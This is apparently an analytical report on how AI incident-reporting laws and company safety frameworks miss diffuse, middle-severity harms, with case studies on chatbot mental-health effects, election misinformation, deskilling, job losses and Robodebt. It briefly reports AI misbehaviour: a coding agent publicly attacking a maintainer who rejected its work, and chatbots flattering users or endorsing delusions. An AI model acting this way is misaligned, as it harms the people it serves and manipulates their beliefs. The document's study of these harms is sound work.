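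Since August 2025, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties, including reporting serious incidents and assessing "systemic risks". The act defines these risks by their reach and their effects on health, safety, rights or society, and sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice names four that every company signing it must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. All of these closely match the conduct listed in SB 53 except manipulation, which can do its damage gradually.

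The EU thus delayed the rules closest to everyday and middle-severity harms and left the rules for the most powerful models in place. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments, which would explain the delay without a preference for dramatic risks. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. The same regulation banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, a harm that would fall below any severity threshold set for catastrophes.

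### Company policies

The leading AI companies set most of their safety thresholds by what a model can do, so that they can act before it hurts anyone. They choose which abilities to track by how much harm those abilities could cause.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. On the five-level scale, thousands of deaths are level 4 and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is level 5. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely only if the harm it threatens is also "instantaneous or irremediable". This excludes most diffuse and cumulative harms that people could still repair, however large the total. In the revision, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and moved persuasion out of the framework.

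Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy described catastrophe in similar terms, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. The 2026 version has thresholds for abilities such as significantly helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to "severe harm" without a death toll or dollar figure. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation, but it covers only models that could change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings enough to cause harm on a severe scale.

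SB 53 has pushed companies toward a lower threshold, because the plans they publish in California must address risks to more than 50 people. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the law. But SB 53 lets companies decide which abilities count as dangerous and what to do about them.

Other policies cover much of the middle range of harms. The usage policies of all three companies ban fraud, harassment and sexual images of people who haven't consented, among other things. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. A frontier safety policy can require a company to hold back a model, while the usual penalty under a usage policy is that a customer loses access. If a coding agent deletes a hospital's records by mistake, the customer may have done nothing to justify a ban.

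### Testing the rules on ten incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues asked whether rules like these would catch the incidents that matter. They used AI laws and older rules for epidemics, banking, aviation and nuclear accidents to draw up eight criteria for when an AI incident needs an international response.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? |
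| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together. |
| 5. Harm | Is the harm of a recognized type, and has it reached level 4 or 5? |
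| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident expose a weakness that exists elsewhere? |

An incident that meets the third criterion goes straight to "escalate", even before anyone gets hurt. So does one that reaches level 4 and spreads across borders. Weaker warning signs lead to an "alert", and the rest are discarded. Gomez and colleagues then worked through ten incidents:

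| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Claude Code to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexual deepfakes of real people | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of mental-health crises | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
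| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate |
| A network linked to Russia seeded AI training data with propaganda | Escalate |

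The criteria worked best for sudden, serious events with a clear cause, such as the espionage campaign. The results for deepfakes and mental health are less certain than they appear in the table. Gomez and colleagues report that both cases escalated because the combined harm was severe enough. But when they scored the harm on the written severity scale, neither case reached level 4 in any category. Both reached level 3 in several categories, and the scale had no method for combining those scores, so the researchers evidently used their own judgment to decide that the cases should escalate.

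Another limitation of the test is that the same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and decided which results were correct. The study can therefore reveal weaknesses in the rules, but not how often those weaknesses matter. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently.

Gomez and colleagues use the exercise and the legal texts to identify four design patterns that cause regulators to miss incidents. One is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon but never learn whether an attack followed. By contrast, governments must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would require early reports where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the warning sign and the resulting harm. The definition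 of a stolen-weights incident that they quote from SB 53 comes from the whistleblower chapter and includes property damage. The narrower definition that governs company reports requires death or bodily injury, which strengthens their point.

Another pattern is judging incidents one at a time. At the peak of one wave, Grok users made about 6,700 sexual deepfakes an hour. Gomez and colleagues would put a single image at level 2 or 3 and the whole wave at level 4 or 5. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues say the AI Act has no working method for spotting patterns, which is slightly too harsh because "widespread infringement" in the Act is a partial one.

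Some thresholds are also impossible to test in practice. To decide whether an AI system has breached fundamental-rights obligations, a developer would have to list every obligation, work out what would violate each one and find signs of violations in its own data. SB 53's numerical thresholds are much clearer, but they leave out a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. DORA instead uses several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or a cost above €100,000.

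The last pattern, that reporting rules assume separate events, matters most for diffuse harms because these are ongoing conditions. If the rule for international spread applies to a chatbot with users everywhere, it applies permanently. Regulators must then either accept a constant alert, which is useless as a warning, or ignore the harm.

Gomez and colleagues trace all four patterns to missing groundwork. Setting a trigger requires agreed definitions of harm, and those definitions depend on someone collecting data. Most of that data now belongs to AI developers, who have the least reason to report it.

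### Alarms for harms that never stop

One proposed remedy for ongoing harms is *tolerance-based monitoring*, an approach borrowed from finance. Banks expect some fraud every month and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. To do the same for chatbots, companies would have to agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously and decide how large an increase they should report to regulators.

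An invented example shows how an alarm might work. Suppose a company checks a random sample of one million conversations each week and normally flags 700 as signs of a crisis. If each conversation is independent of the others, chance alone makes the weekly count vary with a standard deviation of

√(1,000,000 × 0.0007 × 0.9993) ≈ 26.4.

A common choice is to sound the alarm at three standard deviations above normal:

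700 + 3 × 26.4 ≈ 779.

Chance alone would push the weekly count of flagged conversations above 779 about once every 12 years. A week with 850 would therefore be good evidence that something had changed, such as a model update that made the chatbot more flattering.

Real conversations aren't independent, because one person in crisis may have many of them. If flagged conversations came in groups of ten from the same user, the standard deviation would be about 84 and the limit about 951. But with 100 million independent conversations, the limit falls to about 708 per million, low enough that school holidays or a sad news story could push the rate past it. Someone still has to decide which statistically detectable changes matter.

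The more serious weakness is that the alarm treats the baseline as acceptable. At 700 flagged conversations per million, a service with 100 million conversations a week would have 70,000 flagged each week, or about 3.6 million a year, and the alarm would never sound. If an inexpensive safeguard could halve that number, the harm would be badly neglected, but the monitoring would not show it.

The baseline can also creep upward. If the company resets it every month to the latest count, and the count rises by 5% a month, no single rise triggers the alarm. After a year the rate is

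700 × 1.05^12 ≈ 1,257 per million,

an increase of 80%. Keeping the original baseline would catch this, but not a rate that was too high from the start.

Regulators could add an absolute limit. The Bank of England already requires financial firms to define the point at which a disruption to their services becomes intolerable, even if that disruption is normal. Gomez and colleagues allow for fixed thresholds as well as sudden rises, but they warn that without common definitions each developer will set its own baseline. They don't explain how to choose the limit. Choosing one for a chatbot would require knowing how many flagged users would have been in crisis anyway and how many the chatbot made worse.

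### The case for high thresholds

There are good reasons to set a high threshold in a law on frontier models. A company can usually tell whether an incident killed more than 50 people, but lawyers could argue for years over whether it breached fundamental rights. An agency that receives thousands of reports about minor errors may overlook a report of a stolen model. High thresholds also limit the cost to business. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, only about five to eight companies fall under SB 53.

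SB 53 and the RAISE Act also leave other legal duties in place. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals focus on issues such as bias and discrimination. ZwillGen (2025) mentions others on companion chatbots, mental-health treatment and automated decisions. If those laws work, the absence of a harm from SB 53 doesn't show that the harm is neglected.

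Other laws often cover physical injuries from regulated products. American regulators require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, including some without injuries. Makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. This requirement is close to the near-miss rule Gomez and colleagues recommend, and it applies whether or not a device contains AI. A general-purpose chatbot that gives medical advice may fall outside both reporting requirements.

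Anti-discrimination law covers some diffuse harms. An employer whose hiring software rejects far more women than men may be liable even if nobody intended to discriminate. But applicants rarely know how software scored them, and in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects. The law also doesn't help when software harms everyone equally, such as by raising all tenants' rents.

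Consumer law is better suited to small losses. Since 1980, the Federal Trade Commission's policy has been that a small harm to many people can count as a substantial injury. So in principle the agency can add up a million overcharges of $400, which SB 53 doesn't allow. But it first has to find out about them, and companies have no general duty to report them. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of recovering money for consumers.

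Liability law depends on victims who know what happened and have enough at stake to sue. Class actions allow people with small losses to sue together, but many companies' terms of service forbid them. In the cases over rent-setting software, the payments so far look small compared with the alleged harm, though other defendants may still pay. In 2025 more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay about $141 million to settle tenants' claims, less than 4% of the overcharge that the White House estimated for 2023 alone. The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage that November restricted its use of landlords' private data but included no fine. The cases may do more good by changing how the software works than through the payments.

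In the EU, new product-liability rules apply to products sold after December 9, 2026. They cover software, including AI, and treat medically recognized psychological damage as an injury. That makes it easier for a badly harmed chatbot user to sue, but the rules don't cover purely financial losses such as higher rent.

The largest remaining gap is in reporting. Many middle-severity harms are already illegal or open to lawsuits, but often nobody has to count them. California has begun to change this for one of these harms, with a separate law that requires companion chatbot operators to tell the state each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services.

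## Harms spread thinly over many people

Most reporting rules depend on distinct incidents, so they miss harm that builds up over months without one. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that safety testing has a similar weakness, which they call *trajectory neglect*. They argue that when people concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single answers or identifiable incidents, they underestimate harms that depend on a long history of AI use.

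One example is a user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read any one of them would approve it. Over many sessions, though, the chatbot may keep endorsing the same story and learn which explanations the user accepts.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the user starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a colleague is hostile, which is odds of 1 to 9, and each sympathetic reply raises the odds by 5%. One reply moves the user from 10% to 10.4%, which hardly matters. After 60 replies the odds are

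(1/9) × 1.05^60 ≈ 2.1,

or about a 67% chance. A test of single answers can't detect this, because it doesn't show whether the small effects all push in the same direction. Real users also talk to friends, and a later reply can undo an earlier one. The example therefore shows only that acceptable answers can add up to a bad result, and Li and colleagues are careful to claim no more than that.

People may overlook cumulative harm for three reasons: it is hard to notice, hard to attribute and hard to measure. People can picture a catastrophe and inspect the text of a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of trust in one's own judgment has no single moment to picture or text to inspect. Causes are also hard to separate. Someone who grows lonelier while using a chatbot may have become lonelier because of it, turned to it because they were already lonely, or both. Finally, a tester can score an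 answer against a fixed rule, but measuring a change in a person requires choosing an outcome, a starting point and a period of time. Even then, an average can hide a group that is doing badly.

Li and colleagues draw on social media research, including a study which found that people who got approval for expressing outrage went on to express more of it. They hypothesize that chatbots could create a tighter feedback loop, because a chatbot can write a new argument for each user and may remember what worked.

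Of salience, attribution and measurement, only salience has much to do with a bias toward dramatic risks. Cumulative harm is hard to attribute and measure, so even people with no interest in disasters could miss it. Li and colleagues don't measure how much attention each kind of harm gets. They claim that prominent safety discussions emphasize catastrophe, and they cite Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh for support. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found this emphasis in public debate, but they found that the research itself mostly addresses ordinary engineering problems.

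### Psychological harm and dependence

The best-known figures on chatbot users in crisis come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated what share of its users showed certain warning signs in a given week. Its chief executive had recently said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, as Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, points out. Multiplying the two gives these totals:

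| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together. Gomez and colleagues say the 0.07% includes suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI reports those separately.

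The figures include an unknown number of false alarms. OpenAI says it has to accept some in order to find a useful share of rare cases. Suppose that 400 in every million users really have symptoms of psychosis or mania, and a detector correctly flags 90% of them, or 360 people. If it also wrongly flags 0.034% of everyone else, or 340 people, the total would be 700 per million. That matches OpenAI's 0.07%, but nearly half of the flags would be wrong.

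Even a perfect detector would count many people who were in distress before they opened ChatGPT. In a 2023 federal survey, about 5% of American adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users, whether it helps or harms them. ChatGPT's harm is the difference between what happens to its users and what would have happened to them without it. If it made 1% of the 1.2 million suicidal users worse and helped 3%, it would harm 12,000 people a week and help 36,000. OpenAI could still report the same 0.15% if those percentages were reversed.

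OpenAI estimates that an update to its model reduced unsatisfactory replies in these areas by 65% to 80%. More than 170 clinicians had contributed to its research over the previous few months. A fairly short effort seems to have achieved a lot, which is evidence that the problem had been neglected. This evidence is weaker than it looks because OpenAI graded its own replies against its own rules, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and nobody has shown how many users the better replies saved from harm.

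In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for chatbot conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The team used AI models to screen and rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked.

About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In some of these, Claude agreed that spies were following the user, or that the user was a prophet. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the round number the researchers use, would have 76,000 like this every day.

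Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in some cases they had acted on it. In another 0.018%, users had done something that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent messages Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably lower bounds, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never go back and tell it. But when the true rate is this low, a few false alarms could push the estimate too high.

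The check on the AI's ratings was also lenient. On a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, the ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of the right answer in every case that wasn't severe.

The risk was concentrated in personal conversations. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for harm of these kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with this potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains its chatbot to win approval could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse. The potential for harm also rose in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may reflect a change in who left ratings.

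For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could study only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't follow a user from one week to the next, as a test of trajectory neglect would require.

### Experiments on flattery and heavy use

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed people over time and used random assignment to separate the chatbot's effects from the problems that users brought to it. A sycophantic chatbot flatters users or agrees with them too readily. In the longest of their five studies, they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks.

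At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. People with the sycophantic chatbot were also nearly as willing to seek advice from it as from friends and family. But they didn't spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no worse.

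These effects are small, but the experiment gives some reason to think they would be widespread, because they weren't concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that public concern has centered on severe cases such as delusions and suicide, while their results apply to the typical user. Journalists can report on a lawsuit over a teenager's death because it has a victim and a date, but they can't write a news story about a person who enjoys dinner with friends slightly less than before. A bias toward dramatic events could therefore hide most of a harm even while the worst cases get plenty of coverage.

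The experiment has limits. The researchers chose topics where flattery could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They also used a second AI step to strip any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, which made it more neutral than ordinary chatbots. The satisfaction result compares two chatbots, so it doesn't show that using a flattering chatbot is worse than using none. No one yet knows whether the effect would grow, level off or disappear after three weeks.

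In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. The first version of the paper reported that voice users ended up slightly less lonely than text users, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. But voice had led people to spend more time with it, so the adjustment undid part of the benefit of random assignment. According to Li and colleagues, the updated version found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

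In a trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end, more dependent on it and less social. The heavier use may not have caused these differences, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the required five minutes a day, and people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have chosen to use it more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. The average participant used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

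Chatbots can also help. Li and colleagues cite research in which people felt less lonely just after talking to an AI companion. Psychiatric News (2025) describes a trial in which the developers of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, gave 106 of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating access to it. After four weeks, those 106 had improved more than the others, who were on a waiting list. These results may not carry over to general-purpose chatbots. Short-term relief can also coexist with slower harm. In the sycophancy experiment, people felt better after each conversation with the flattering chatbot but became less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one.

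Psychological harm looks partly neglected when judged by the four questions from the first section. Its total size is unknown. California will soon count crisis referrals, but hardly anyone has to report the milder effects. AI companies are best able to act, since they control how their chatbots respond. But they have a commercial reason not to, because 54.6% of people in another of Ibrahim's studies preferred the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three styles. Total spending on the problem is also unknown, but reducing flattery need not be expensive, since Ibrahim and colleagues made a neutral chatbot with little more than written instructions and a second editing step.

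### False answers

Before the November 2026 congressional elections, a consulting firm tested seven chatbots on questions voters might ask. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good paid for the test and reported the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). The report covers 151,872 answers about 63 close races and found large differences between answers in English and in Spanish.

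NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) drew wide attention to a nonprofit's test of chatbots. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), adds that 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on Claude's website.

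The 13.9% error rate is an average over test answers. It isn't the rate a typical voter would see, because more people use ChatGPT than Claude, and ChatGPT did better than average. The rate also depends on what counts as a mistake. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a different study, in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated.

Suppose that 10 million Americans each asked a chatbot one question about how to vote. At a rate of 5.9%, 590,000 of them would get an answer that could mislead them. Most would notice the mistake or vote anyway. If one in 100 failed to vote because of it, 5,900 votes would be lost, an average of about 14 in each of the 435 congressional districts. That would rarely change a result, although errors could cluster in one state with an unusual deadline. Some of these people would have found wrong information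 even without a chatbot.

On these numbers, the harm looks closer to minor than to middle-severity, because level 3 on the scale is for things like systematic voter suppression. It may still be neglected, because much of it seems easy to prevent. If Claude had matched ChatGPT's error rate of one in ten, it would have made about 70% fewer errors on these questions. A chatbot could also send people to their state's election office. No law requires the companies to count these errors, and the public learned of them only because a nonprofit paid for a test.

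### Loss of skill

False answers do more damage when people can no longer spot them. Some of the best evidence on how AI affects professionals' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for precancerous growths. In a 2025 study, researchers compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centers performed *without* AI before and after the centers started using AI to highlight possible growths. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

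The likely explanation is that doctors who got used to the AI looked less carefully without it. However, nobody assigned the AI at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. The doctors also became busier.

In a smaller randomized experiment published in 2026, the Anthropic researchers Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers, to complete a task using an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about it afterward, compared with 67% for those who didn't. This shows that AI can keep people from learning a new skill, but the experiment covered only one task and didn't measure the loss of existing skills.

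Losing a skill isn't always a harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. What matters is how often people will need the old skill and what happens if they don't have it. Suppose a country performs 100,000 colonoscopies a year, and AI is unavailable for 2% of them. If the Polish result holds, doctors would miss growths in an extra

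2,000 × 6% = 120 patients.

If AI raised the detection rate by three percentage points in the other 98,000, it would find growths in 2,940 more patients. The country would be much better off with AI, even though its doctors had become worse at working alone. The balance would change if a software failure made the AI unavailable for months, or if the doctors stopped noticing when it was wrong.

No one knows how large this harm is across all professions, and almost no one has to report it. Many hospitals already track how often each doctor finds growths, so they could check for lost skill at little cost by looking at that rate in procedures done without AI. Few lawyers, accountants or programmers have a comparable record. Their employers are the obvious choice to test them, but an employer that expects AI always to be available has little reason to pay for testing.

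### The missing white-collar jobs

The largest of these harms may fall on people who were never hired. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

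Estimating a missing job means guessing how many there would have been. The researchers extended the growth of 2005 to 2019, which gives about 33.4 million white-collar jobs in 2026, compared with an actual 31.9 million. The result is very sensitive to that choice. If growth since 2019 would have been half a percentage point a year slower even without AI, the expected number after seven years would be

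33.4 million / 1.005^7 ≈ 32.3 million,

and the gap would shrink to about 0.4 million. A different method can also make it larger. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, counted jobs in finance, information, and professional and business services, and found a shortfall of about 3 million. Levanon is the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist.

AI's share of the gap is even less certain. The researchers mention higher interest rates and a correction after companies hired too many people during the pandemic as other possible causes. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so AI can't have started the decline, but it could have prolonged it. Output in these industries kept growing as employment fell. That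 could be because AI was doing some of the work or because companies had become more efficient in other ways.

The evidence on young workers is mixed. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries where AI is widespread, but barely changed in the economy as a whole. However, Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and hiring managers in which 46% of employers that had at least explored AI said they hired more entry-level workers in 2025, and 13% said they hired fewer.

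The survey counts employers, so it doesn't measure the number of jobs. If 46 small firms each hired five more people and 13 large ones each hired 50 fewer, most firms would report growth or no change, but there would be 420 fewer jobs. The survey also doesn't show what those employers would have done without AI.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations and found no detectable effect on employment in those where people use AI most. But they found slower wage growth, and estimated the loss at $28 billion or more a year. That falls between level 4 of the scale, which ends at $10 billion, and level 5, which starts at $100 billion, so it still counts as a middle-severity harm. Their results deserve some caution because they work for an investment firm and because they found the largest effect among low-paid service workers and none among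 top earners. That pattern is hard to reconcile with a technology that mostly does office work.

Even if AI caused only a small share of the missing jobs, this would be a middle-severity harm. If AI caused a tenth of the 1.5 million missing jobs, and each of those 150,000 people instead found work paying $15,000 a year less, the loss would be $2.25 billion a year, which is level 4. This estimate leaves out the benefits. Customers may pay lower prices, companies may earn more, and some people will get jobs that wouldn't otherwise exist. A full account would subtract these benefits, but they often go to people other than those who lose income.

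American employers usually have to give notice of mass layoffs, but no federal law requires them to report people they decided not to hire. A graduate who gets no offers can't tell whether AI was the reason. No one is clearly responsible either, because the employer, the AI company and the government each affect the outcome but none has a duty to prevent it.

Jobs are among the public's main worries about AI, so harm to them already gets attention. Knowledge of its cause and of what would help is missing. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal by Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, to spend some of the gains from AI on creating jobs in areas such as caregiving and education. Without an estimate of how many jobs each dollar would create, no one can say whether the harm is neglected in the sense that matters for setting priorities.

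### What long-term evaluation would measure

Li and colleagues want developers to test chatbots over whole histories of use. A tester could have a simulated user raise the same worry over many sessions, with pauses, changes of subject and different memory settings. The tester would check whether the chatbot became more certain about something still unresolved, stopped mentioning alternatives, or brought up a fear the user had shared in another context. Simulated users can help show how a chatbot behaves, but studying loneliness or dependence requires real people.

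Those studies would need to take measurements before people start using the chatbot and repeatedly afterward, with random assignment where possible. They would track benefits as well as harms, and look for groups that do much worse than average. Comparable studies of work would test employees' skills without AI every few months and record hiring as well as layoffs.

The number of participants needed rises quickly as the effect gets smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, using the usual cutoff for statistical significance, each of two groups needs about

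15.7 / d² people.

Detecting an effect of 0.20, like the one on social satisfaction, takes about 390 people in each group. An effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300. Rare, severe harms are even harder to detect. If 0.07% of users normally show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, detecting a 50% increase, to 0.105%, would take about 112,000 people in each group.

No university could easily recruit that many volunteers, but AI companies already have the users. They could give a less flattering version of a chatbot to a random group of users and compare them with users of the standard version over several months. This would show how much of its users' distress a chatbot causes or relieves, which OpenAI's published figures do not show.

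Monitoring for these harms would also require companies to connect a person's most private conversations over a long period. Li and colleagues warn that safety monitoring could itself become a form of surveillance. They recommend asking for consent, collecting as little data as possible and deleting it after a limited time. A company could reduce the risk further by sending users a short survey and keeping only the answers, not the conversations. But people in crisis may be the least likely to respond, so the method that best protects privacy could miss them.

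Studies also take time, and companies now replace their models every few months. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 with a model from November 2024. A developer would probably retire a chatbot before a two-year study of it ended. Researchers can partly avoid this by studying features that outlast a single model, such as flattery or memory. Li and colleagues would also match the amount of evidence to the product, requiring long-term studies for a companion meant for daily use but not for a tool with a single, limited task.

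## Failures that injure hundreds or cost millions

Some failures leave evidence such as debt letters, bank transfers, images or server logs, which makes them easier to investigate than a gradual loss of skill or confidence. Investigators can often count the victims and work out what went wrong, but the response can still be slow. In the best-documented case, an Australian welfare program, government lawyers questioned the method before the program began, but officials still used it for almost five years.

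### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for programs that Australia's welfare agency ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. The programs predate modern language models and their central error was simple arithmetic, but they are relevant here because a computer applied that error to hundreds of thousands of people.

Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, while the tax office's records show income for the whole year. Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch between the two as a reason to look at someone's file. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, and contacted the recipient and sometimes the employer before deciding whether there was a debt. Robodebt made the mismatch itself the evidence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved, describes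 the method, which went roughly like this:

1. Take the person's yearly wages from tax records.
2. Divide them evenly among the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. Compare this average with the income the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, ask the person to prove that they reported their income correctly.
5. If they can't, demand repayment of the benefits they would not have received at the higher income.

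The demands went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so people might need payslips several years old. If they didn't provide evidence, the system could automatically add a 10% penalty, according to the inquiry report reposted by Self-Employed Australia.

An example with invented figures and simplified benefit rules shows what went wrong. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of Australia's tax year. They then stop work to study, and receive a student payment of A$500 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights. Their average income over the year is

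(13 × A$2,000) / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

Suppose the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$400. The student earned nothing while studying and was entitled to the full A$500. The average makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 each fortnight and should have received A$300 less. The false debt is therefore

13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$400) = A$3,900,

or A$4,290 with the penalty, for a person who reported everything correctly.

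This resembles what happened to Deanna Amato, whose 2019 test case led the government to admit the scheme was unlawful. She had worked full-time for half the tax year and then claimed a student payment. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, writing for Austaxpolicy, found that few recipients had the steady income that averaging assumed. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had stable income all year, and no more than 10% of those on any payment he studied did. Some people had under-reported their income, so not every debt was wholly false, but averaging couldn't show who they were or how much they owed.

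The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts the unlawful debts under the Robodebt scheme at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The average is about A$4,100 per person, which is level 1 on the five-level scale. According to *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a public inquiry, the government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Even this smaller sum is about US$490 million, so the total is level 4. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a count of more than 500,000 victims.

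A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, found that the scheme also caused multiple suicides (Chronicle.lu, 2025, carrying a Reuters story). The deaths alone would put it at level 3 or above.

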